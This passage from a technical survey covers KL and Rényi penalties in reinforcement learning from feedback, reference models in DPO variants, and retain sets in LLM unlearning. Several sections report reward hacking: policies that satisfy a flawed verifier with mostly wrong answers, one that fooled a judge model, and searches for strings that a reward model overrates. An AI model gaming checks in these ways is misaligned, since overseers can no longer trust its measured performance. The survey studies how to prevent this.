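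Lengthening the conversation without raising the budget lowered the divergence per token, but empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total divergence of a response or conversation instead of the average per token.

A limit of 10 nats lets a policy turn a behaviour that occurs once in 22,000 conversations into the norm. Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers would keep answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence in even one in 22,000 real conversations. They infer that the policy stayed within 10 nats of the model but was more than 10 nats from the people behind the model's training data. That inference rests on a guess about human conversations, which they did not measure. The experiment also leaves one step of the theory untested, because silence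 is a simple strategy for reasons unrelated to its score. It does show that a one-time divergence from the model can produce a lasting change in a policy's behaviour, which is the mechanism the proof uses.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the demonstrators and gives each act the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three hypotheses give an act probabilities of 30%, 5% and zero, the imitator gives it zero. The remaining probability goes to asking a person for help. As long as the set includes the true description of the demonstrators, every act is at most as likely under the imitator as under the demonstrators, so a policy within 10 nats of the imitator is also within 10 nats of the demonstrators. Nobody yet knows how to build such an imitator for a language model. Cohen and colleagues also expect that staying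 this close to human behaviour could limit a system capable of more than people are.

### Reward errors with heavy tails

Even if the reference model were a perfect copy of trustworthy people, keeping the divergence from it small might not be enough to make training safe. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this depends on how the reward model's errors are distributed. The paper treats the reward as the sum of a response's true quality and an error. The error has a heavy tail if the probability of an error falls more slowly than any exponential function as the size of the error grows, as it does for returns in financial markets.

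If the rewards of the reference model's responses have a heavy tail, a policy can reach any average reward, however high, while its divergence from the reference model stays arbitrarily small. When the heavy tail comes from error in the reward and true quality has a light tail, the policy's average quality ends up no higher than the reference model's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it.

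For example, suppose the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for any x above 1. Suppose also that a policy copies the reference model, except that it gives a response with error above a threshold a small fraction of the time.

| Error threshold | How often the reference model exceeds it | How often the policy exceeds it | Gain in average reward | KL divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10⁹ | 1 in 100 | about 15 | 0.15 |
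| 100,000 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 1 in 10,000 | about 15 | 0.0024 |
| 10,000,000 | 1 in 10²¹ | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 15 | 0.00003 |

The policy in the bottom row behaves like the reference model all but one time in a million, so its true quality is practically the same, but its average reward is 15 points higher. With a light tail, such a gain would require a much larger change in the policy. For example, if the error exceeded x with probability e⁻ˣ, a gain of 15 points would require a KL divergence of at least 12 nats from the reference model. A heavy tail also makes the formula for the optimal policy unusable, because the total Z that it divides by becomes infinite.

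Like the theorem on unprecedented events, this one shows that bad policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both keep growing, in which case true quality might improve too. Capping the reward rules out the problem but can create another. For instance, an agent that trades stocks with capped rewards is penalized no more for an enormous loss than for a large one.

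They also prove that if quality and error are independent and both have light tails, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit. The result depends on independence, as their counterexample shows. In it, the reward model's scores are wrong only for responses of middling quality. Hard optimization for reward then favors middling responses with errors that raise their scores over good responses that are scored accurately, and average quality falls back to where it started.

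Existing reward models seem to have light tails. Kwa and colleagues used Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, to score 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat, and the scores looked roughly normally distributed. Its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to interpret. They also searched for strings that the reward model would overrate, but the best one was so improbable that giving it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by about 0.02 points. They could not search every string, so an exploitable one may still exist. Since policies trained on such reward models do get worse under hard optimization, Kwa and colleagues suspect that the cause is errors that depend on the quality of the response, which a KL penalty is not guaranteed to protect against either.

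### Limiting Rényi divergence instead

KL takes so little notice of the policies in the table because it averages the logarithm of each probability ratio. In the bottom row, some responses became 10¹⁵ times as likely, but the logarithm of that is only about 35, and the policy gives them once in a million times. Rényi divergence averages a power of the ratio instead:

D_α(P ‖ Q) = ln [ Σ P(y) · (P(y)/Q(y))^(α−1) ] / (α − 1)

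Rényi divergence approaches KL divergence as its order α approaches 1. As α grows, it approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio of the policy's probability to the reference's, and a quantilizer limits this ratio. At order 2, the three policies in the table have divergences of 11.5, 16.1 and 20.7 nats, so Rényi divergence rises across the three policies while KL divergence falls.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, prove that a fixed limit on Rényi divergence, at any order above 1, also limits how much average reward a policy can gain. The proof requires the probability of a reward above x to fall at least as fast as exp(−x^θ), up to scale, for some θ above zero. Many heavy tails meet this condition, but power laws such as the 1/x³ in the table do not. For that tail, limiting the order-2 divergence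 still limits the gain, because the variance is finite and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then caps the gain at about 1.1 points for a divergence of 1 nat. Both results prevent the average reward from inflating without bound, but neither guarantees that true quality rises.

To compare KL and Rényi penalties, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, against a smaller reward model and used a stronger reward model to judge true quality. They created heavy tails by raising the size of each reward to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and keeping its sign. At the 8th power, a reward of 3 becomes 6,561 while a reward of 1 stays at 1. Under a KL penalty, the judge's scores rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the reference. Under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, the scores typically rose and levelled off.

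In a second experiment, the policy attacked a reward model directly with strings of tokens that didn't have to make sense, so the heavy tails came from the reward model's weaknesses. The pattern was the same at orders 2 and 4. Zhang and colleagues kept β at 1 in both experiments. Rényi divergence never decreases as its order rises, so the higher orders were also stronger penalties, which may explain some of the stability. Tuning β separately for each order would show how much of the stability this explains.

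### When the reference model already cheats

Pass-or-fail rewards have no tail, but training on them can still go wrong. Developers often train models on mathematics and code with a verifier, an automated check that compares an answer with a known solution or runs a program against tests. Some wrong answers pass the check. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, call such answers "hacks" and analyze whether a KL penalty keeps them rare.

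If the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model is 0.02 nats, Pinsker's inequality keeps the policy's probability of hacking within 10 percentage points of the reference model's. If the reference model hacks 1% of the time, the policy hacks at most 11% of the time. If the reference model hacks 30% of the time, the policy hacks between 20% and 40% of the time. The penalty limits how much the policy changes, but not whether hacks become more or less common, so it keeps hacks rare only if the reference model rarely hacks.

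Guaranteeing even this bound can leave little room for learning. Moya and colleagues show that, under idealized training that starts at the reference model, the divergence cannot exceed the rise in the pass rate divided by β. If 60% of the reference model's answers pass, the pass rate can rise by at most 40 points, so guaranteeing a divergence of at most 0.02 nats requires a β of 20. At that β, the optimal policy's odds of giving an accepted answer over a rejected one are only about 5% higher than the reference model's.

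Moya and colleagues also prove that no method that uses only the verifier's judgments can do better. Two tasks can share a verifier while the correct answers in one are the hacks in the other. Training is then identical in both, so a method that reduces hacks in the first must reduce correct answers in the second. A KL penalty faces the same limit because it compares the policy with a reference model and uses no information about correctness. The result rules out a guarantee that covers every task, but a penalty may still help on a particular one.

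The mix of answers at the start of training matters a great deal in these experiments. In a simplified simulation with no KL penalty, correctness improved along with the pass rate when hacks initially made up 10% of accepted answers. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout the recorded run.

They then trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace digits according to rules, with a verifier that checked only the last two. Every prompt contained a hint in which only those two digits were correct. At the start, 30% of the model's answers were correct, 30% were hacks and 40% were rejected. An ideal KL-penalized policy would keep the one-to-one ratio of correct answers to hacks, because both earn the same reward. But after 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts passed the verifier and only 2.2% were correct. When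 Moya and colleagues audited a quarter of the accepted answers for correctness and used the results to steer training, the share of correct answers was 95.2%.

### Resetting the reference during training

A fixed reference can still prevent a collapse in accuracy. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on school mathematics with another small model as the judge. Without a penalty, the model fooled the judge and its real accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. With a KL penalty, its accuracy rose to 55.5%. When a rule reliably checked the answers instead, the penalty made almost no difference for this model and lowered a 0.5B model's accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2%.

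Ackermann and colleagues also tested reference resets, in which the current policy replaces the reference model after a set number of training steps. The task was to summarize Reddit posts, and a strong reward model judged each summary against a reference summary. The figures are the share of comparisons that the trained model won:

| Model | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
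| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets helped less on AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions. They scored slightly better than a fixed reference at 0.5B, slightly worse at 1.5B and clearly worse at 3B, where resets had a win rate of 49.2% and the fixed reference had 52.8%. The best method at all three sizes used no reference model and instead penalized large gradients, which steers training away from policies whose reward would drop sharply after a small change in the network's parameters.

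In theory, resetting the reference only weakens the penalty. Each round multiplies the previous policy's probabilities by the same exponential of the reward, so the optimal policy after i rounds is the one a fixed reference would give with β divided by i. If two answers start equally likely and 70% of people prefer the first, three rounds at β = 1 raise the first answer's share from 50% to 70%, 84% and 93%. But when Ackermann and colleagues trained Pythia 1B against a fixed reference with a range of weaker penalties, no setting matched the results of resetting. They attribute the difference to the path training takes. Late in each round, as the gradients shrank, the reward model became more accurate on the policy's responses, so the next round began with a more reliable reward.

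These results weaken the case for limiting distance from the original model. On the summarization task, policies did better when they moved away from it in stages, and a single weaker penalty did not produce the same benefit. The results do not show that resets are safe, because win rates on summaries are weak evidence about rare harmful acts. Each reset also weakens the original safety argument, because the penalty then limits only how far the policy moves from the previous round's result. If that result already exploited the reward, the next round's penalty would not discourage the exploit. A developer who relies on the penalty for safety would therefore have to check each new reference for such exploits before training against it.

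## The reference model in direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same optimal policy as reward maximization with a KL penalty, but it learns from a fixed set of pairs of preferred and rejected responses instead of sampling from the policy during training. For each pair, the reference model sets how far the policy has to move before the pair stops contributing much to training.

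### The loss in terms of two margins

DPO starts from the formula for π*, the optimal policy under a KL penalty. Solving it for the reward gives

r(y) = β ln [ π*(y) / π_ref(y) ] + β ln Z

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so Z cancels. DPO then substitutes the policy being trained for π* and adjusts that policy to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. The log ratio of the policy to the reference replaces a separate reward model.

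The loss is easiest to read in terms of two margins:

policy margin = ln π(preferred) − ln π(rejected)

reference margin = ln π_ref(preferred) − ln π_ref(rejected)

loss = −ln σ( β · (policy margin − reference margin) )

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A positive margin means that a model gives the preferred response the higher probability. The code in the RLHF Book's *Lecture 6* also subtracts the reference's log ratio from the policy's. When the reference model is frozen, its margin acts as a fixed offset for each pair.

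The offset matters because of how the loss responds to a change in the policy margin. Each pair's update is proportional to β times a weight:

weight = σ( −β · (policy margin − reference margin) )

If training starts from the reference model, the policy and reference margins are equal at first, so every pair begins with a weight of 0.5, including pairs that the reference model gets badly wrong. A pair's weight falls toward zero as its policy margin rises above its reference margin.

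The weight thus depends on how far the policy has moved from the reference on a pair, whether or not it favours the preferred response. Suppose β = 1 and the reference margin is +3 on one pair and −3 on another. Once the policy margin has risen by 2 on each pair, both pairs have a weight of 0.12. The policy margin is then +5 on the first pair and −1 on the second, so the policy still favours the rejected response on the second pair.

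### Premature satisfaction

In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) use the second pair to illustrate what they call premature satisfaction. The reference model makes the rejected response about 20 times as probable as the preferred one. Training has reduced this ratio to 2.7, so the policy still makes the rejected response more probable, but most of the training signal is gone.

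Their correction, Hybrid-DPO or HyPO, replaces the reference margin with zero whenever it is negative and otherwise leaves DPO unchanged. In the example, the weight becomes σ(1), or 0.73. The table follows the same pair from the start of training:

| Policy margin | DPO weight | HyPO weight |
|---|---|---|
| −3 (start) | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| −2 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| −1 | 0.12 | 0.73 |
| 0 (tie) | 0.05 | 0.50 |
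| +1 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

These figures exaggerate the effect in ordinary training, where β is much smaller. Yuan and colleagues chose between 0.01 and 0.1 for DPO. At β = 0.01 and a reference margin of −3, the weight would still be 0.49 when the policy reached a tie. Real margins can be far larger, because log probabilities add up over every token of a response. With a reference margin of −50 and the same β, the weight at a tie would be 0.38 under DPO and 0.50 under HyPO, so DPO would still learn from the pair, but more weakly.

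Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) had already described the problem in terms of the loss in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*. Every pair starts at a loss of ln 2 (0.69). They prove that the policy ranks a pair correctly only once its loss has fallen to ln(1 + exp(β · reference margin)). At β = 1, that threshold is 0.31 for a reference margin of −1 and 0.05 for a margin of −3. The average loss can therefore fall a long way while the policy corrects few rankings.

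Chen and colleagues observed this when they trained three models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2 7B, on Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences. In the one run they describe in detail, on Pythia 2.8B, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model misranked when validation loss reached its lowest point, where a developer would normally stop. Most of the improvement in the loss came from wider margins on pairs that were already ranked correctly.

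The objective itself allows correct rankings. Chen and colleagues calculated how a policy would rank pairs if it optimized the objective perfectly on accurate preference data. For the open model Zephyr-7B-DPO, such a policy would rank a median of 99% of pairs correctly over a range of β values, while the actual model ranked 42% correctly. Real training ends far from that optimum, and the reference margins strongly affect which pairs the policy has learned by then.

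### How often reference models misrank pairs

Yuan and colleagues measured reference margins on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 61,000 training pairs, for three versions of Llama-3-8B. The most aligned version had already been trained on preferences with SimPO, which uses no reference model, but its margin still favoured the rejected response in about 45% of pairs. The margins of the pretrained and SFT versions did so more often.

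Some of these errors arise largely because preferred responses tend to be longer, which makes them less probable. Chen and colleagues found that four preference-tuned models ranked 40% to 42% of pairs correctly on another dataset, AlpacaFarm. Dividing each log probability by the length of the response raised the figure to only 53% or 54%.

The labels can also be wrong. Chen and colleagues note that most preference datasets rely on a single rater or release only the majority's choice, so a pair that split people 51 to 49 looks the same as a unanimous one. In their examples, the pairs that were easiest to learn generally had less ambiguous labels. A negative reference margin means that the reference model ranks the two responses in the opposite order from the label, but either could be wrong.

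A model that misranks a pair may still write good answers, since users never ask it to choose between those two texts. Chen and colleagues compared ranking accuracy with win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's answer to a baseline's. Both rose early in DPO training, but as the model's parameters moved further from their starting values, ranking accuracy kept rising while win rate fell.

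They saw a similar pattern when they multiplied the reference margin by factors between 0 and 2. The two measures moved together when the reference had more influence. So the offset slows the correction of rankings, but it also seems to keep the policy in the range where correcting them improves its answers. Removing it everywhere could therefore do harm, which is one argument for HyPO's more selective change.

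### What HyPO gains

Yuan and colleagues report that HyPO improved on DPO by an average of 41.2% in relative terms, but that version includes two other changes. It uses a SimPO-trained model as the reference instead of the SFT model, and it requires the policy to beat the reference margin by an extra 10 nats. Separate runs on Llama-3-8B-Base show what each part contributes. The figures are win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions, after an adjustment for response length:

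| Method | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| DPO | 24.3% |
| HyPO's correction alone | 28.8% |
| Correction and extra margin | 29.3% |
| Correction and SimPO-trained reference | 33.2% |
| All three | 34.7% |

The correction alone added 4.5 points, and the better reference added about the same amount. The correction also raised the share of validation pairs that the policy ranked correctly from 55.9% to 60.4%, so the policy still failed to rank about 40% of them correctly.

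Results on other tests were mixed. The full version of HyPO had the highest average over six standard benchmarks in three of four settings. But on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scored below DPO in three of the four. On Llama-3-8B-Base, it scored 49.7% and DPO scored 54.7%.

Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that HyPO may amplify errors in the data. If a pair is mislabeled and the reference model assigns higher probability to the better response, DPO reduces the weight on that pair as soon as the policy begins to follow the label, but HyPO keeps training the policy toward the worse response.

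Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Keep the Best, Forget the Rest*, take nearly the opposite approach. They argue that when the reference model is poorly aligned with people's preferences, ambiguous pairs can dominate training. Their method, RAPPO, filters the pairs that the reference model doesn't clearly rank correctly, discarding those with the highest loss. *Clear Preferences Leave Traces* (2025) also uses the reference model's probabilities to select pairs. On MT-Bench, a conversation test graded by GPT-4, models trained on the selected pairs scored 0.1 to 0.4 points higher than models trained on the full dataset.

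HyPO relies on the label when it conflicts with the reference model, whereas RAPPO treats the conflict as a sign that the pair may not be useful. Which method works better should depend on how many of the disputed labels are wrong. A developer could estimate that by having several people relabel a sample of those pairs.

### Choosing the SFT checkpoint

Cha and Cho argue that the field has overlooked whether the usual reference, the SFT model, is the right one. A developer who follows this convention still has to choose among the checkpoints saved during SFT. Developers usually choose the one with the lowest validation loss, meaning the one that gives the highest probability to example responses it hasn't trained on.

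Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) find in *Select Before Use* that this rule often picks a poor checkpoint. They attribute this to a conflict between the two training stages. SFT rewards imitation, while preference training requires a model to distinguish better responses from worse ones. Suppose one checkpoint gives a good response a log probability of −100 and a bad one −98, and another gives them −104 and −110. The first has the lower loss on the good response but ranks the pair wrongly. The second imitates the good response less closely but ranks the pair correctly, with a reference margin of +6.

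Validation loss cannot detect this difference because it doesn't involve the rejected response. Consistent with this, Chen and colleagues found that fine-tuning several pretrained models on preferred responses alone barely improved ranking accuracy. They considered this unsurprising because such training contains no information about which of two responses is better.

Li and colleagues propose a score called RewardRank to choose the checkpoint. It estimates how well each candidate agrees with the preference objective before any preference training, so a developer can compare checkpoints without running DPO on each one. In experiments following the Zephyr recipe, a public procedure of SFT followed by DPO, they report that using the selected model as the reference raised the length-controlled win rate by up to 67.6% over the baselines. This gain is relative, so a baseline of 10% would rise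 to at most about 17%.

Other findings suggest that the SFT stage affects what preference training can achieve. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (2025) found that lowering the learning rate during SFT improved win rates after DPO by up to 6 percentage points, or 25% in relative terms. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* reports a similar effect in reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. As SFT of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B went from 1 to 5.8 passes over the data, the share of problems the model solved within ten attempts after reinforcement learning fell from 81% to 48%. Checkpoints that scored better before reinforcement learning tended to score worse afterward. Reinforcement learning improved a second model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, from every checkpoint.

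None of these results isolates the effect of the reference model. In the usual procedure, the SFT checkpoint is both the reference model and the starting point of training, so a better checkpoint could help just by giving the policy a better start. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to start every run from the same checkpoint and change only the reference.

Software can also make the reference differ from the starting policy by accident. Many developers fine-tune with an adapter, a small set of extra parameters stored apart from the original network. According to the model card *dpo implicit reward*, if a developer loads a base model with its SFT adapter and lets the TRL library derive the reference, TRL switches the adapter off and uses the raw pretrained model. Changes made during SFT then count toward the policy's progress on each pair, and the initial weights on the pairs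 are no longer all 0.5. The developer can avoid this by merging the adapter into the network first.

### Stronger, updated, multiple and absent references

A reference model that differs from the starting policy can direct training toward particular pairs. Suppose β = 1 and the policy begins with a margin of −1 on a pair. A stronger reference with a margin of +2 gives the pair an initial weight of 0.95, so training concentrates on a pair that the stronger model ranks correctly and the policy ranks incorrectly. A reference with a margin of −3 would give the same pair an initial weight of 0.12. *Pre-DPO* (2025) reports that a "guiding" reference model improved methods that were already well tuned, without extra data or an external model.

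In *Not All Preferences are What You Need for Post-Training*, Dong (2025) found large gains from bigger references. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user queries, a 0.5-billion-parameter model won 14.5% of comparisons when trained with a reference of its own size and 22.5% with a 10-billion-parameter reference. But Dong's method also uses the reference to select which 40% of tokens to train on, and Dong describes the reference as a teacher. Distillation with preference data from a 10-billion-parameter teacher reached 20.3%, so much of the gain may come simply from learning from a larger model.

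Other methods update the reference during training or remove it. TR-DPO replaces the frozen reference with one that follows the policy, much as reference resets do in reinforcement learning. SimPO, which has none, divides each response's log probability by its length and requires the preferred response to lead by a fixed target. Yuan and colleagues compared these methods on four models, again by length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0:

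| Method | Reference | Mistral-7B Base | Mistral-7B Instruct | Llama-3-8B Base | Llama-3-8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Frozen | 22.6% | 35.1% | 24.3% | 40.9% |
| TR-DPO | Updated during training | 24.9% | 36.5% | 31.8% | 46.7% |
| SimPO | None | 27.3% | 38.4% | 30.7% | 46.0% |
| HyPO (full version) | SimPO-trained, negative margins set to zero | 32.8% | 38.9% | 34.7% | 49.5% |

Updating the reference and removing it both beat ordinary DPO on all four models. Removing it worked better than updating it on Mistral but slightly worse on Llama. HyPO performed best on all four, but its reference had been trained with SimPO, so HyPO had an extra round of preference training. The comparison did not include ORPO, another method without a reference model.

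Apart from the division by length, SimPO's loss is the DPO loss with a fixed target as the reference margin for every pair. A developer who uses SimPO no longer depends on the relative probabilities that a particular reference model assigns to the two responses in each pair, but does assume that all pairs should have the same target.

*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (Sun, 2026) keeps the DPO reference but also trains the policy away from some of the reference's answers. The method, DPOP, generates the reference model's answer to each prompt by always choosing the most probable next token. Whenever the policy still ranks a preference pair wrongly, training also lowers the probability of that answer. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this raised the length-controlled win rate from 41.8% under DPO to 46.4%. Some of the reference's answers may be acceptable, and Sun leaves open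 how to tell which ones to penalize.

A reference that combines several models can still depend heavily on one of them. Multi-reference preference optimization (MRPO) takes a weighted harmonic mean of the models' probabilities, which is low if any one of them is low. For example, if two equally weighted models give a response probabilities of 50% and 0.1%, the combined figure is about 0.2%. MRPO's original scheme weights each model by the size of its margin on the pair, ignoring the sign, so a model that strongly favors the wrong response gets as much weight as one that favors the right response by the same margin.

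In *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, Wu and Echarghaoui (2025) tested this scheme, several new ways of setting the weights, and a variant that adds up a separate DPO loss for each reference. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with seven reference models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. On the safety dataset SafeRLHF, single-reference DPO beat every multi-reference method with six of the seven references. The same was true on UltraFeedback, except that a method that weighted each reference by its accuracy on validation pairs had the highest average, though the error bars left its lead uncertain. The original multi-reference methods failed on UltraFeedback because their gradients became undefined within five batches.

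Wu and Echarghaoui conclude that the choice of a single reference matters little. They compare using a reference to ridge regression, a statistical method that pulls estimates toward zero to keep them stable, even though nobody thinks zero is the right answer. On this view, the reference model only keeps the policy's text coherent, and the policy learns nearly everything from the preference pairs.

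Wu and Echarghaoui's finding and Li and colleagues' can both be true, despite their apparent conflict, if the starting policy accounts for most of the effect. Wu and Echarghaoui always started from the same model and changed only the reference, whereas changing the SFT checkpoint in the usual procedure also changes the starting policy. Wu and Echarghaoui's test was also small, with one pass over 5,000 pairs, which may be too little training for different references to have much effect. And they measured accuracy on held-out pairs, which Chen and colleagues found can rise while the quality of a model's own answers falls.

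### Win rates and their judges

Most of the other comparisons use win rates, usually judged by another language model. Yuan and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 as the judge, and on AlpacaEval the same version also wrote the answers against which the trained models were compared. HyPO's 34.7% on Llama-3-8B-Base therefore means that GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to its own about a third of the time.

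The training labels often come from models too. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, relabelled UltraFeedback with PairRM, a small model used in place of human raters, and evaluated the results on AlpacaEval, where another model is the judge. An improvement in such a study shows that training on one model's preferences raised the policy's score from another model. The labeller and the judge each add a standard of good behaviour to the one that the reference model supplies.

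A high benchmark score doesn't guarantee that a reward model is a good standard. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested reward models for social bias, including five that scored between 83.2 and 95.0 on RewardBench, the usual benchmark for reward models. As the title indicates, the better models were not always less biased.

A judge's preference for long answers can change whether removing DPO's reference model appears to be an improvement. In Sun's experiments, DPO beat SimPO, which has no reference model, on raw win rate by 39.5% to 37.7% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and by 70.4% to 66.1% on Gemma-2-9B, but DPO's answers were also longer. After AlpacaEval's adjustment for length, SimPO led by 44.0% to 41.8% on Llama and by 73.1% to 66.9% on Gemma.

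## Retain sets and the knowledge that unlearning damages

Knowledge closely related to the forget set is usually the most at risk in unlearning. Adding text about this knowledge to the retain set can help protect it, but may also teach the model what the developer was trying to remove. Developers therefore have to decide how closely related the retain set should be to the forget set.

### The unlearning loss and two standards of success

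Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should LLMs Forget*, write the usual sum of a forget loss and a weighted retain loss as

L(θ) = E_forget[ ℓ_f(y | x; θ) ] + λ · E_retain[ ℓ_r(y | x; θ) ]

θ stands for the model's parameters, each E is an average over one of the two datasets, and λ is the weight on preservation. The forget loss ℓ_f falls as the model becomes less likely to give the unwanted responses. The simplest method, gradient ascent, increases the ordinary training loss on the forget set and has no retain loss.

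The retain loss ℓ_r usually either trains the model on the recorded answers in the retain set or penalizes changes from the original model's outputs or activations on that set. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods of each kind and found that training on recorded answers damaged other knowledge more. A likely reason is that the original model's probabilities for every possible next token contain more information about its behaviour than a single correct answer does.

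A low retain loss shows only that the model still does well on the retain set. A second standard is a model retrained from scratch without the forget data. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this retrained model as what unlearning should approximate. Xu and colleagues also treat it as the ideal, although retraining a large language model for every unlearning request would cost far too much.

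A model retrained without certain data may still classify much of it correctly. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) gives an example from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs. A classifier retrained without the forget images still labelled 38.4% of them correctly, presumably because related images remained in its training data. The paper's unlearning method reduced this accuracy to 0%, far below the retrained classifier's. Compared with the retrained classifier, it also lost more accuracy on test images adjacent to the forget set (78.2% against 83.9%) than on other test images (81.1% against 83.4%).

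The same thing happens with text. TOFU is a benchmark in which researchers teach a model facts about invented authors and then make it forget some of them. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) found that a model trained on everything except the forget set still correctly answered a considerable share of the questions about that set. The paper suggests that the model infers some of the answers from similar examples that remain in the training data.

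The right standard depends on why the developer is unlearning. If someone has asked a company to delete their data, retraining the model without that data shows how it would behave if the data had never been included. If the developer wants to keep weapons knowledge from users, matching a retrained model is not enough when that model could still work out the answers.

### The choice of Wikitext

Li and colleagues built the WMDP benchmark, a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, as a proxy for knowledge useful in an attack. They then applied unlearning to biology and cybersecurity. They excluded chemistry because they were unsure that the safety benefit would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities.

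They collected a retain set for each subject. The biology set was a sample of general biology papers, without the forget papers or any that matched keywords for the hazardous topics. The cybersecurity set came from GitHub searches for terms such as "databases" and "operating systems". But they found their method worked better when the retain text was clearly different from the forget text, "so as not to relearn the unlearned knowledge". They therefore used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and released the subject sets for others to try.

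The table shows the accuracy of two open models before and after unlearning. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and guessing gives 25% accuracy in every row.

| Test | Zephyr-7B before | Zephyr-7B after | Yi-34B before | Yi-34B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 65.5% | 29.3% | 76.3% | 30.9% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 42.9% | 24.9% | 45.8% | 29.2% |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.5% | 57.0% | 72.9% | 69.0% |
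| College biology | 65.3% | 64.6% | 88.2% | 81.9% |
| Virology | 52.4% | 22.9% | 56.6% | 27.7% |
| College computer science | 50.0% | 47.0% | 67.0% | 52.0% |
| Computer security | 63.0% | 50.0% | 84.0% | 46.0% |

The damage is barely visible in the overall MMLU score, because a drop of 29.5 points in one of 57 subjects lowers an equally weighted average by only about half a point. Even a retain loss weight of 5,000, which Li and colleagues used on Zephyr, did not prevent the damage.

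The subject sets might not have protected these two subjects. The keyword filter probably removed much of the virology from the biology set, and none of the search terms for the cybersecurity set concerned security. To protect introductory virology, a developer would need a retain set that includes it.

In a side experiment, Li and colleagues made Zephyr unlearn ordinary school and university subjects, then tested it on a related subject each time. Its accuracy on jurisprudence fell from 71.3% to 32.4% after it unlearned international and professional law, but its accuracy on mathematics fell only from 34.6% to 33.5% after it unlearned physics. To accommodate such losses, they proposed giving the public the unlearned model and giving approved users, such as virology researchers, the original.

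Researchers now more often test RMU, a method that Peleg and colleagues credit to the same paper. RMU pushes activations on forget text in a random direction instead of toward a novice's activations. Researchers still use Wikitext as the retain set, and newer tests show damage that doesn't appear in subject scores. Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RA²*, put a WMDP question before each MMLU question and graded only the MMLU answer. RMU lowered Zephyr's MMLU score from 58.1% to 56.5% without the added question, and from 55.9% to 29.5% with it.

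In one of their examples, the RMU model was asked which pigment makes plants green. It answered correctly when given the question alone, but produced "This is a saaaa" when the question followed a harmless preface about a biosecurity review. The retain set contained no prompts that mixed harmless questions with words from the forgotten subject, so the model could behave normally on each retain text and still fail on such prompts.

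### A linear example

A model with two weights shows why distant retain data can miss nearby damage. Suppose it predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ for input (x₁, x₂), and both weights start at 1. The developer wants the prediction at (1, 0) to fall to 0 and uses (0, 1) as the retain set. Training on (1, 0) changes only w₁, because w₂ is multiplied by zero there.

| Input | Role | Prediction before | Prediction after | Change |
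|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | Forget set | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| (0, 1) | Retain set | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | In neither set | 1.4 | 0.6 | −0.8 |

The model's output on the third input shifts 80% as much as its output on the forgotten one, because the dot product of the two inputs is 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.8. The retain loss stays at exactly zero, so increasing its weight λ changes nothing. In a language model, the activations correspond to these input coordinates. Activations on introductory virology presumably overlap with those on dangerous virology much more than activations on a typical encyclopedia article do.

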